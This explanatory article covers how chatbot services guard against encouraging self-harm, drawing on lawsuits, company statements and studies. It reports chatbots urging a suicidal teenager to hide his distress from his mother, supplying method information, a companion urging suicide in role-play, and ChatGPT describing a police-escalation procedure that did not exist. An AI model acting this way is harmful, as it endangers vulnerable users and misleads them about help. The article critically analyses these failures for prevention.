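# Preventing chatbots from encouraging self-harm: safeguards in the model and the user interface

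## Self-harm risk and the parts of a chatbot service

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most widely used, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn patterns from a great deal of text and generate replies a fragment at a time. Most people use chatbots to look things up or get work done, but some also write to them about distress, including thoughts of suicide. Chatbots have at times responded to these people by supplying information about self-harm, endorsing suicidal thinking or discouraging them from seeking help, and families have sued over deaths that followed. Anyone in the United States or Canada who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom, Samaritans offers a similar service.

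*Encouragement* here means any output that makes self-harm more likely by endorsing it, supplying the means, urging secrecy or discouraging help. Failing to respond to a warning sign is an *omission*. The difference matters for design. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a 29-year-old woman whom ChatGPT did not encourage to die. A human therapist would have had to report the danger she was in, but ChatGPT reported it to nobody. ChatGPT did recommend the 988 lifeline to her, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), though it is unclear whether she contacted it. The omission therefore lay less in the wording of the replies than in the service around them, which had no way to bring in another person.

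### The path of a message

A model's *developer* is the company that trains it, and the *deployer* is the company that offers a chatbot built on it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. Many smaller companies pay to use another firm's model to build their own products, such as a *companion chatbot*, which acts as a friend, partner or character over a long relationship. The *interface* is everything around the model that the user encounters, including screens, notices, session limits, account settings and alerts.

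When a user sends a message, the deployer's software assembles the text that the model will receive. This text starts with the *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions on the chatbot's tone, its limits and sometimes a fictional persona. The earlier messages of the conversation follow, and then the new one. Some services add notes from previous chats, a feature usually called memory. The model retains nothing between messages, so anything the software leaves out of this text cannot influence the reply.

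The model then generates an answer, and its training shapes the content. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and point towards help, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the company was also moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

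Most large services add a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller model that labels messages or conversations, to detect signs of self-harm risk. Services use these labels differently. OpenAI's classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. In Claude, a classifier triggers a *crisis banner*, a notice that comes from the interface rather than the model and offers a helpline or other human support. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compare these arrangements in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They note that Meta supplies a classifier for its Llama models but lets each company that builds on them decide whether to use it. The most restrictive response is a *hard stop*, a fixed reply that ends or blocks the exchange and gives only a referral.

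The answer now appears on the user's screen, with or without a banner, and usually no one else reads it. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations to a small review team when users seemed to be planning to harm others, and the team could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz, describing company practice in early 2026, knew of no company that passed such cases either to the police or directly to a human helper. Even where a company has reviewers, there can be too many messages for them to handle. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

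A service can also alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that parents were receiving safety notifications about their teenagers' use. It also announced that adults would soon be able to name a *trusted contact*, whom the service would alert if it detected serious risk.

### What clinicians mean by risk

The everyday word "self-harm" covers thoughts and behaviors that clinicians distinguish. *Non-suicidal self-injury* is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. *Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of ending one's life, which range from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan for how or when to act. Planning may lead to preparation. A *suicide attempt* is an act of self-injury with at least some intent to die. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a structured set of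 questions that helps clinicians from different professions describe these degrees of severity in the same terms.

The right help depends on whether a person is having suicidal thoughts or injuring themselves without wanting to die. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which Saltz and Leibowicz count among the treatments with the most rigorous evidence, teaches people who injure themselves other ways to get through intense emotion. For suicidal thoughts, it may add safety planning, in which the clinician and patient write down the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, social supports and emergency contacts, and agree how to put lethal means out of easy reach. The two conditions often occur in the same person, and past self-injury is one of the most reliable indicators of later suicide risk, so a chatbot is wrong to treat self-injury as trivial because the user denies wanting to die.

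In a *warm handoff*, a helper connects a person directly to another human helper. Giving someone only a helpline number is neither a warm handoff nor a safety plan. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told Michigan Public that people who intend to die need a connection to someone who is trained in suicide risk assessment and has the tools to get them into care.

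Suicide risk can also change quickly. Researchers have measured this by prompting people on their phones several times a day to rate their suicidal thoughts. *Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* cites one such study of 54 people who had recently attempted suicide and who answered four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings differed markedly from the previous one, by at least one standard deviation, and the ratings followed no steady trend. Suicidal thoughts can go from low to high intensity within a few hours. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* also found substantial swings among 51 patients aged 12 to 18 in German psychiatric hospitals, who rated their thoughts seven times a day for a week. Both groups were already seriously ill, so the size of the swings may not carry over to the general public. But Saltz and Leibowicz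 describe people moving towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation, so a chatbot's assessment of someone's first message can be out of date later in the same conversation.

Even an accurate assessment of a person's present state does not show what they will do. Whether someone goes from suicidal thoughts to an attempt depends on more than the thoughts. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of 23 real-time studies, points to reduced fear of death and greater tolerance of pain, both of which can change from day to day. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

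Machine learning has not solved the problem of predicting who will self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves and correctly ruled out 91% to 95% of the rest. But where the outcome is rare, almost all flags are false. Suppose that one person in 10,000 will go on to serious self-harm, and that an algorithm is ten times as likely to flag such people as to flag others. A flagged person then has about a 0.1% chance of serious self-harm, which is the figure the review gives for low-prevalence populations, so about 999 of every 1,000 flags would be false.

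These algorithms forecast future behaviour, which is much harder than recognising that somebody is expressing suicidal thoughts now. A chatbot service can attempt to recognise those thoughts, and it should offer help based on what a person has expressed, without waiting for proof that they will act.

### How many people are affected

In the best-known estimate, OpenAI calculated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent appeared in 0.05% of messages.

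OpenAI warned that small changes in method could shift these numbers considerably. They depend on automated detection, which involves a trade-off between *recall*, the share of true cases caught, and *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. The weekly estimate also leaves out people who hint at a plan without stating it. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but OpenAI's update that month gave no new percentage. If the old percentage still held, the weekly total would be about 1.35 million.

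Far more people use chatbots for ordinary emotional support. The fullest data on young Americans come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. In November 2025 they surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of these users, more than 40% did so at least monthly, 63.3% had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult.

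Other surveys give lower or higher figures, largely because their questions and respondents differ. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among all US adults, the share was 10% in February 2026, and 4% used chatbots for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share using them for emotional support was twice as high among adults under 30 as among all adults. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study of people who already use generative AI, which found that nearly a third used it for such support, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

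*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, only 2.7% of whom reported using chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of these chatbot users were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, although around two-thirds still wanted more. Most of them therefore had someone else to talk to, but the few teenagers who matter most for prevention may be isolated and have only a chatbot. A survey of users in general can easily miss them.

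### Why people confide in chatbots

Chatbots are available at night, cost little or nothing and seem private and non-judgemental. Other help is often hard to get. McBain and colleagues note that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites long waiting times in the United Kingdom, the cost of therapy in China and a scarcity of psychiatrists in Kenya. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that a call will lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay.

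In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for advice rated it helpful, though far more chose "somewhat" (66.7%) than "very" (25.0%). Someone who describes a frightening thought for the first time and gets a calm answer that suggests whom to call may well be better off than someone who stays silent. But the survey did not assess the quality of the advice or what happened to the people who took it, and the researchers caution that a high rating may partly reflect flattery.

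Designers therefore have to consider the risks of refusal too. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless or help-seeking request because it mentions self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation during a crisis can amount to abandoning the person, and may itself cause harm.

### Why a model produces harmful replies

A model can encourage self-harm without any intent to hurt, partly because of how developers train it. People compare replies and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's model until its replies score well. People tend to like agreement, so this process rewards it, and researchers call the resulting habit *sycophancy*. On most subjects it produces harmless flattery, but when someone writes that their family would be better off without them, agreeing confirms one of the beliefs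 that can lead to a desire for suicide. A skilled therapist would acknowledge the pain and then gently question the belief.

Commercial aims can have the same effect, since a company may want users to like the chatbot and keep talking. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone judged that a new version went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language. OpenAI gave more weight to performance metrics than to the team's concern. This shows that a company can notice sycophancy before release and still give it too little weight.

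Role-play creates a different danger. A language model first learns by predicting how a text continues, and bleak stories tend to stay bleak. If the system prompt or the user has set up a character, the most consistent next line may be one that no responsible person would write to someone in distress. This risk is especially high for companion chatbots, because staying in character is much of their appeal. The model may also mistake a sincere statement for part of a game. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically claims to be able to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with curiosity, which would reinforce it.

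Finally, the model may lack the context that would reveal what a request means. A factual question that is innocent from a student can mean something else from a person who described despair an hour earlier. If that person described it in a separate chat, the text sent to the model may not include it. Most chatbots also have no access to a record of past attempts or self-injury, the information that clinicians value most. Memory across chats can fill some of the gap, but Saltz and Leibowicz warn that it can also carry delusions from one conversation to the next and deepen dependence on the chatbot. Even with a full record of a *multi-turn conversation*, in which earlier messages can change the meaning of later ones, the model may not answer safely. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a chat grows longer, so the model can become less reliable at responding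 to signs of danger as they accumulate.

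## What failed in four known cases

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from lawsuits, in which each side selects the messages that help it. No court has yet decided what happened in any of these cases. The chat logs are still unusually detailed evidence because they record what the model wrote and when. Designers can use them to tell whether a safeguard failed or had never been built.

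### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, and within a few months he was writing to it about suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations after his death and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* quotes the chats at length, but includes only what the parents' side selected from seven months of messages.

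The early replies resemble what OpenAI had trained the model to write. In December 2024 Adam wrote that it calmed him to know suicide was possible if things went badly wrong. ChatGPT acknowledged how hard this was to share and told him he was not alone. But it also said that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts as a way to regain control. This was sycophantic because it accepted his belief as well as his feeling.

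By March the model was telling Adam that he was describing suicidal ideation, and when he disclosed preparations it called the ideation active. It also told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to, much as a good counsellor might. But recognising the risk did little to change its later responses. The parents allege that Adam repeatedly asked about methods and that ChatGPT gave him detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources attached. In one exchange it resisted at first and then answered, although his earlier messages showed why he was asking. When he wrote that he would end his life that night, it gently suggested reaching out for help and continued the conversation.

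The most troubling exchanges are about whether Adam should let other people see his distress. After one suicide attempt, he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT advised him on hiding it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see it and she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that he was not invisible to it. Three days later, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, it told him it was wise for now not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to, and offered their conversation as the first place where someone would really see him. Adam was asking for someone to stop him, and ChatGPT steered him away from the people who could have. If the quotations are accurate, ChatGPT encouraged self-harm by helping him keep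 it secret, even though on other days it recommended that he seek help.

Some replies partly protected him. After another attempt, ChatGPT correctly warned him that he could be in grave medical danger even though he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. When he injured himself in April, it gave first-aid advice. But when he played the injury down, it began discussing his depression and did not press him to get urgent care. No other person became involved as a result of either exchange.

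According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory included the user's age, 16. If these figures are right, detection came closer to working than any other protection. A sevenfold rise over four months in a 16-year-old's messages is much harder to explain away than a single message with an ambiguous score of 50%. The strongest signal was in the account's history, and the service apparently did nothing with it.

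Two other numbers in the complaint deserve less weight. The lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, but ChatGPT's total would include every reply that used the word to discourage him or to offer a helpline. They also claim, citing OpenAI's documentation, that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a program that labelled every message harmless would be more accurate, at about 99.95%.

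The service did not end or restrict Adam's conversations when he discussed self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports his parents' allegation that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They also accuse the company of removing protections that ended such conversations before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It is uncertain whether ending the conversations would have helped him, since doing so can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. But the service could have permanently refused to give his account information about self-harm methods, or alerted a parent. ChatGPT had no parental alerts at the time, and OpenAI announced plans for parental controls only after the family sued.

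OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, calling the death devastating and denying responsibility for it. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. He had told ChatGPT that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and had bypassed its safeguards.

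Much of this is compatible with the parents' account. Their own complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it acknowledges that ChatGPT offered crisis resources. The 100 referrals are evidence that one protection kept operating, so it would be wrong to say that ChatGPT only encouraged him. But the parents' complaint is about the rest of what ChatGPT did. A helpline number does not make a dangerous answer in the same reply safe, and if someone has not acted on dozens of referrals, another identical one is unlikely to help. The misuse argument may carry weight in court, but it is a poor guide to design because people in a suicidal crisis are the users the safeguard exists for, and designers should expect some of them to try to get around it.

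The suit is still pending. In February 2026 a judge joined it to eleven others against OpenAI (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported joining the cases and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a single judge could take them over.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a companion service on which people talk to fictional characters, and had become intensely attached to a character based on one from television. A similar death had attracted attention in 2023, when a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a character on the Chai app. Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in October 2024. Lawyers in the OpenAI cases, some of whom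 also represented Garcia, describe hers as the first US wrongful death suit to bring such claims against an AI company.

Garcia alleged that her son grew more isolated as his relationship with the character deepened. In his last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the character told him to come home to it as soon as possible. That line is ordinary in a romantic story, but a boy who has said he is thinking of dying, and who regards the character as someone he might join, can take it as an invitation to die.

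Published excerpts from the chats show that the character had also objected when he spoke of killing himself. A safeguard that operates only through a persona takes on that persona's motives, and here the character objected as a lover who could not bear to lose him. The objection was a protection of sorts, but it gave him another reason to feel bound to the character and did not direct him to anyone outside the story.

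Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* reports that Garcia and another family that sued Character.AI say it lacked the more important protections, "standard system-wide flags or prevention mechanisms" for content about suicide and self-harm. Without such protections, no part of the service outside the role-play could detect when a child was describing something real. The teenagers in both cases had also talked to characters that presented themselves as mental health professionals. Such a character may lead a child to believe that a competent adult already knows about the problem.

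His age made each of these gaps worse. Adults can also misread a romantic persona, but a service that admits 14-year-olds has to assume that some of its users have little experience to help them judge one. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations with characters for users under 18. This removes the exposure instead of relying on the service to catch each dangerous exchange.

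In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's suit to proceed. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling encouraged other families to think such suits could survive. It did not establish any facts, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

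In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The suit therefore ended without a trial of those allegations or a finding on whether Character.AI had contributed to the boy's death.

### Nomi and the decision to stay in character

Nomi is an app where people create an AI companion and talk to it over weeks or months. Early in 2025, a user reported that his companion had encouraged him to kill himself and told him how. He said he was testing the product's limits through role-play and did not intend to act on the advice. His report is therefore evidence about the product, not about its effect on a person at risk. But the service had no way to confirm that he was safe, and no safeguard intervened.

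Garcia's lawyers described protections that a company had failed to build, whereas Nomi's maker left out a safeguard on principle. When the user asked for one that would interrupt such conversations, the company answered that it did not want to censor its AI and that blindly rejecting sensitive topics had serious consequences of its own. Its chief executive, Alex Cardinell, had explained this thinking in an interview in May 2024, before the user's report. Hepburn recounts that the journalist Casey Newton asked him what would happen if a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell replied that the companion would go on communicating as itself, without resorting to "corporate-speak", and would work out what would best help the user. Newton thought the company plainly ought to intervene in such a case and found it absurd to put staying in character first.

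Cardinell's position has some merit. A person who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may take a sudden scripted notice as a rejection, at the moment when rejection is most dangerous. If the person has told no one else, the chatbot's tone may well affect whether they listen to a suggestion to call someone.

Nomi assumed that the companion could judge what would help the user, and left the whole decision to the part of the service most exposed to the fiction. The model making that judgement had spent weeks producing whatever suited the character and the story, and the user's report shows that such a model can end up encouraging self-harm. A company can keep a warm tone and still use other protections. The interface can show a crisis banner while the character continues to speak kindly, and a classifier that takes no part in the role-play can block a reply before it reaches the screen.

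General-purpose assistants were already doing better on this narrow point. When Hepburn wrote to ChatGPT as a person in crisis, it recommended a helpline. When she added that she was suicidal, it urged her more directly to contact a professional, a helpline or someone she trusted, and gave her the 988 number. Her test of Claude exposed a different fault. She had reached her subscription's usage limit, so when she wrote that she was suicidal, she received only a notice telling her when she could write again. The model may have been able to respond, but the deployer's software blocked her message, so a commercial limit overrode all the safety protections.

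The Nomi report did not concern a death and has not led to a court ruling, so the only public evidence is the user's account and the company's statements.

### Joshua Enneking and the escalation that never came

Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old American, died by suicide in August 2025. That November, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, including one on behalf of his mother, Karen Enneking. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits involved six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, and that all the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

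Enneking had told ChatGPT about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His family says ChatGPT told him that a conversation would go to the authorities once it included an imminent plan with specifics. Nobody contacted the authorities, although his family says he later gave ChatGPT specifics and described the steps he was taking.

If the account is accurate, ChatGPT described a procedure that did not exist, since OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time. The model appears to have written a plausible description of how a service like ChatGPT might work. Language models do this readily because they can easily predict a sensible escalation policy from their training text, but the company's actual policy may not appear in that text or in the system prompt.

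An error like this can lead someone who wants to be stopped to describe a plan in the belief that this will bring help and, when none comes, to conclude that nobody cares. Someone who fears the police may instead withhold the details that a helper would need. The family's account also suggests that the model could recognize danger, since it could explain when a person at risk would be reported. But the conversation had no route to another human being, as in the case of Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old woman whose danger ChatGPT reported to nobody. Even if ChatGPT also gave Enneking helpline numbers, they would not have corrected his belief about what it would do.

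Building a reliable way to alert other people is difficult and raises hard questions about privacy and consent. Telling users truthfully that the service has no such system is simpler, and the failure to do so may have been the easiest one in these cases to prevent. A deployer can state in the system prompt what the service does and does not do when a user is at risk, and can check before release that the model repeats this accurately under repeated questioning.

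The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Enneking suit among the wrongful death claims in the same San Francisco proceeding as the Raines'. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees both. In August 2026 he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law, while the families say it is a product and its design choices are defects. Neither the Raine suit nor the Enneking suit has produced a decision on whether ChatGPT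 contributed to a death.

### Sixty-nine messages

Individual cases don't show how often a chatbot responds well or badly to the same person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the full logs of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made an impossible discovery in physics. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

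There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers had a language model label them. Using the three previous messages as context, the model scored how well each message matched each of 28 descriptions, including "user expresses suicidal thoughts". It gave that label to 81 messages. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

They examined what the chatbot wrote over the next three messages. In 66.2% of cases it acknowledged the person's painful feelings, in 56.4% it discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These categories overlap because a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling and also do either of the other things. In at least a third of cases, the chatbot didn't encourage self-harm, but it didn't discourage it or refer the person to help either. Such omissions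 were more than three times as common as encouragement in these logs, but they can be easy to miss in lawsuits, which focus on the chatbot's worst sentences.

The 9.9% amounts to about seven of the 69 messages. If the messages were independent of one another, statistical uncertainty alone would put the underlying rate between roughly 5% and 20%. The true uncertainty is larger because they are not independent, as one person in crisis may write many such messages to the same chatbot in the same week. Labelling adds further uncertainty because the researchers checked the users' suicidal messages by hand but relied on the language model to classify most of the replies. In a sample covering all 28 descriptions, the model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. For harmful replies, the researchers accepted only the model's most confident labels, which reduces false positives but may have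 left some encouragement uncounted.

The larger reason for caution is how the 19 were recruited. Some answered a survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, that sought volunteers to discuss unintended harm from chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally, and a few were referred by journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Someone who wrote to a chatbot in despair, received a sensible answer and called a friend would have had no reason to volunteer and would not have qualified. The 9.9% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a chatbot will encourage self-harm when an ordinary user is in distress.

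The sample is unrepresentative in other ways too. The four participants who gave their ages were between 30 and 55, so the study offers little guidance on teenagers. GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced, accounted for 81.0% of the conversations. Moore and colleagues present the work as a description of what happened to these people, not as an estimate of a general rate.

Read that way, the logs support several of the lawsuits' allegations. They show that a model can discourage self-harm in one message and facilitate it in another, which makes it more plausible that the Raines' account and OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals are both true. Many participants went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, and the researchers infer that giving out phone numbers may not be enough for everyone. They also report that every participant received messages in which the chatbot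 misrepresented its sentience or its abilities. Enneking's family describes false claims about abilities, but the researchers' evidence for such claims is weak because the language model's labels for them agreed with the human labels barely more often than chance.

### What the cases can show about causation

To establish that a chatbot's message caused a person at risk to act as they did, investigators would need to know what the person would have done if the message had been different. A chat log can confirm what the chatbot wrote, but it doesn't provide that comparison.

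Counting deaths cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide, because many people who use them would die by suicide anyway. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at the worldwide rate of roughly nine people in 100,000 each year, about 80,000 of them would die every year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of those would have told it how they felt. Court records also leave out people who stayed alive because of a good reply, so the cases cannot show whether chatbots do more good than harm.

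A chatbot might contribute to a death in several ways, and the evidence for each is different, so the content of the conversations can narrow the question. ChatGPT almost certainly did not start Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, since his parents and OpenAI both say he described having had them for years. The information it gave him may have mattered. His parents say he used it, while OpenAI replies that he had found such information elsewhere. That would weaken the link but not remove it, because suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, and even a delay in finding an answer may allow the worst of a crisis to pass.

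Adam wrote that he wanted somebody to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT told him to keep his condition hidden. This seems the most plausible point at which a different reply could have changed the outcome. Other websites could have given him facts about suicide, but they were not answering him while he was deciding whether to reveal himself. Even with a different reply, he might have kept silent, and his family might not have understood what they found.

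Another missing step was an alert to his parents. Its effect would have depended on when it arrived, what it told them and what care they could obtain, and no chat log contains those facts. In Enneking's case, the missing step was contact with the authorities, and its effect is also uncertain. Some people who fear a police visit would have stopped confiding in the chatbot once they knew that doing so could lead to one.

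*OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use*, a law firm's summary of the Raine case, explains that the court will have to consider whether the alleged failures were a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so jurors could accept everything OpenAI has said about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and still hold the company liable. They could also find that ChatGPT wrote indefensible things but that these did not contribute to his death. Either verdict would concern only Adam and would not establish how much risk the chatbot posed to other young people.

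To measure that risk, researchers would have to follow similar people over time under different safeguards. A company could make this comparison by introducing a new protection to some users before others, though it would need a great many users and a lawful way to learn what happened to them. Moore and colleagues call for long-term studies and ask companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases. Until such studies exist, the size of the effect will remain unknown. The faults in the replies are much less uncertain, because advising a suicidal 16-year-old not to confide in his mother is a product failure whether or not it altered what he did.

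## Dividing protections between the model and the interface

In several of these cases, one part of the service worked while another failed. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information along with crisis resources. Joshua Enneking's family say ChatGPT told him about an escalation procedure that OpenAI had not built. A chatbot service needs protections in both the model and the interface, because each can do things that the other cannot.

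A crisis banner appears beside the model's reply without changing it, so the user may see a helpline number and encouragement to self-harm on the same screen. To prevent that, the deployer's software has to check each reply before the user sees it and block any that encourages self-harm.

A well-trained model can write out a phone number, but it cannot put a call button on the screen, count the hours someone has spent talking or message a relative unless the deployer has built software to do so. Protections can also differ between parts of one product. ChatGPT offered mental health resources in text but not in voice mode when Hepburn tested it with suicidal language.

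### Models without their developer's interface

Many deployers never receive the developer's interface. Some pay to use a model through an API, which lets one company's software send text to another's and get a reply. Others download a model with *open weights*, meaning that the developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Both kinds of deployer get the protections trained into the model but have to add any others themselves. For example, Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes training Claude to respond supportively, but places automated detection and the crisis banner in Anthropic's own consumer app, so a company that builds a companion chatbot on Claude should not expect the banner to be included.

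*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models in roughly this bare condition, with only a standard instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and set weighted criteria for a good final reply. Three language models, checked against clinicians' judgements, graded the replies. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those for offering resources and 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource step in 35.3% of conversations. In 18% of those conversations, the final reply offered no route to human help.

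A banner with a helpline notice could fill much of that last gap, because the interface can show it whatever the model writes. It would do little for de-escalation, which has to happen in the model's reply. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta offers for download, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, against 93.3% for the best model. A deployer that downloaded it and added no safeguards would have a chatbot that often gave no sign of noticing a crisis.

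Deployers can also undo a developer's safeguards, either by putting a persona in the system prompt or by *fine-tuning*, which changes the model itself through further training on chosen examples. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companion services about their practices between July and September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, one service, Chub AI, relied entirely on models that members of the public had fine-tuned, and had further tuned more than half of these itself. It did not check users' messages or the models' replies for self-harm. Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia.

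Users also write personas. In response to Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI said it had strengthened its guardrails, but the technology news site Futurism later found dozens of suicide-themed characters on the platform. Better training might make such characters respond more safely, but only the deployer can remove them from the catalogue.

eSafety holds that deployers using someone else's model remain responsible for filtering what goes in and what comes out. Nomi, whose chief executive had defended leaving the companion in character, told the regulator that it later added a hidden, permanent instruction to every companion to reject encouragement of self-harm. That is an improvement, though the instruction is one more piece of text for the model to weigh against the persona. It cannot stop a bad reply that the model writes anyway.

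### Three layers and six companies

Saltz and Leibowicz sort protections into three layers. The *model layer* covers what developers train a model to do and how they test it. The *product layer* is roughly the interface. The *policy layer* contains the rules and processes for automated and human review, including when to escalate a case. Each layer needs its own evaluation: adversarial testing for the model, user studies for the product, and, for the policy, checks on whether reviewers follow the rules.

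The policy layer is a useful addition because a protection can fail without a technical fault. A classifier may flag a message correctly and the interface may be able to show an alert, but nothing happens if nobody is assigned to act. OpenAI's moderation system reportedly flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages, so his case looks like a failure of this kind. However, the scheme leaves out products that other companies build on the main developers' models. This is a large omission because deployers of those products are the most likely to assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem.

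Saltz and Leibowicz also compared six companies' published approaches as of February 2026:

| Company | Approach to replies | Other protections |
|---|---|---|
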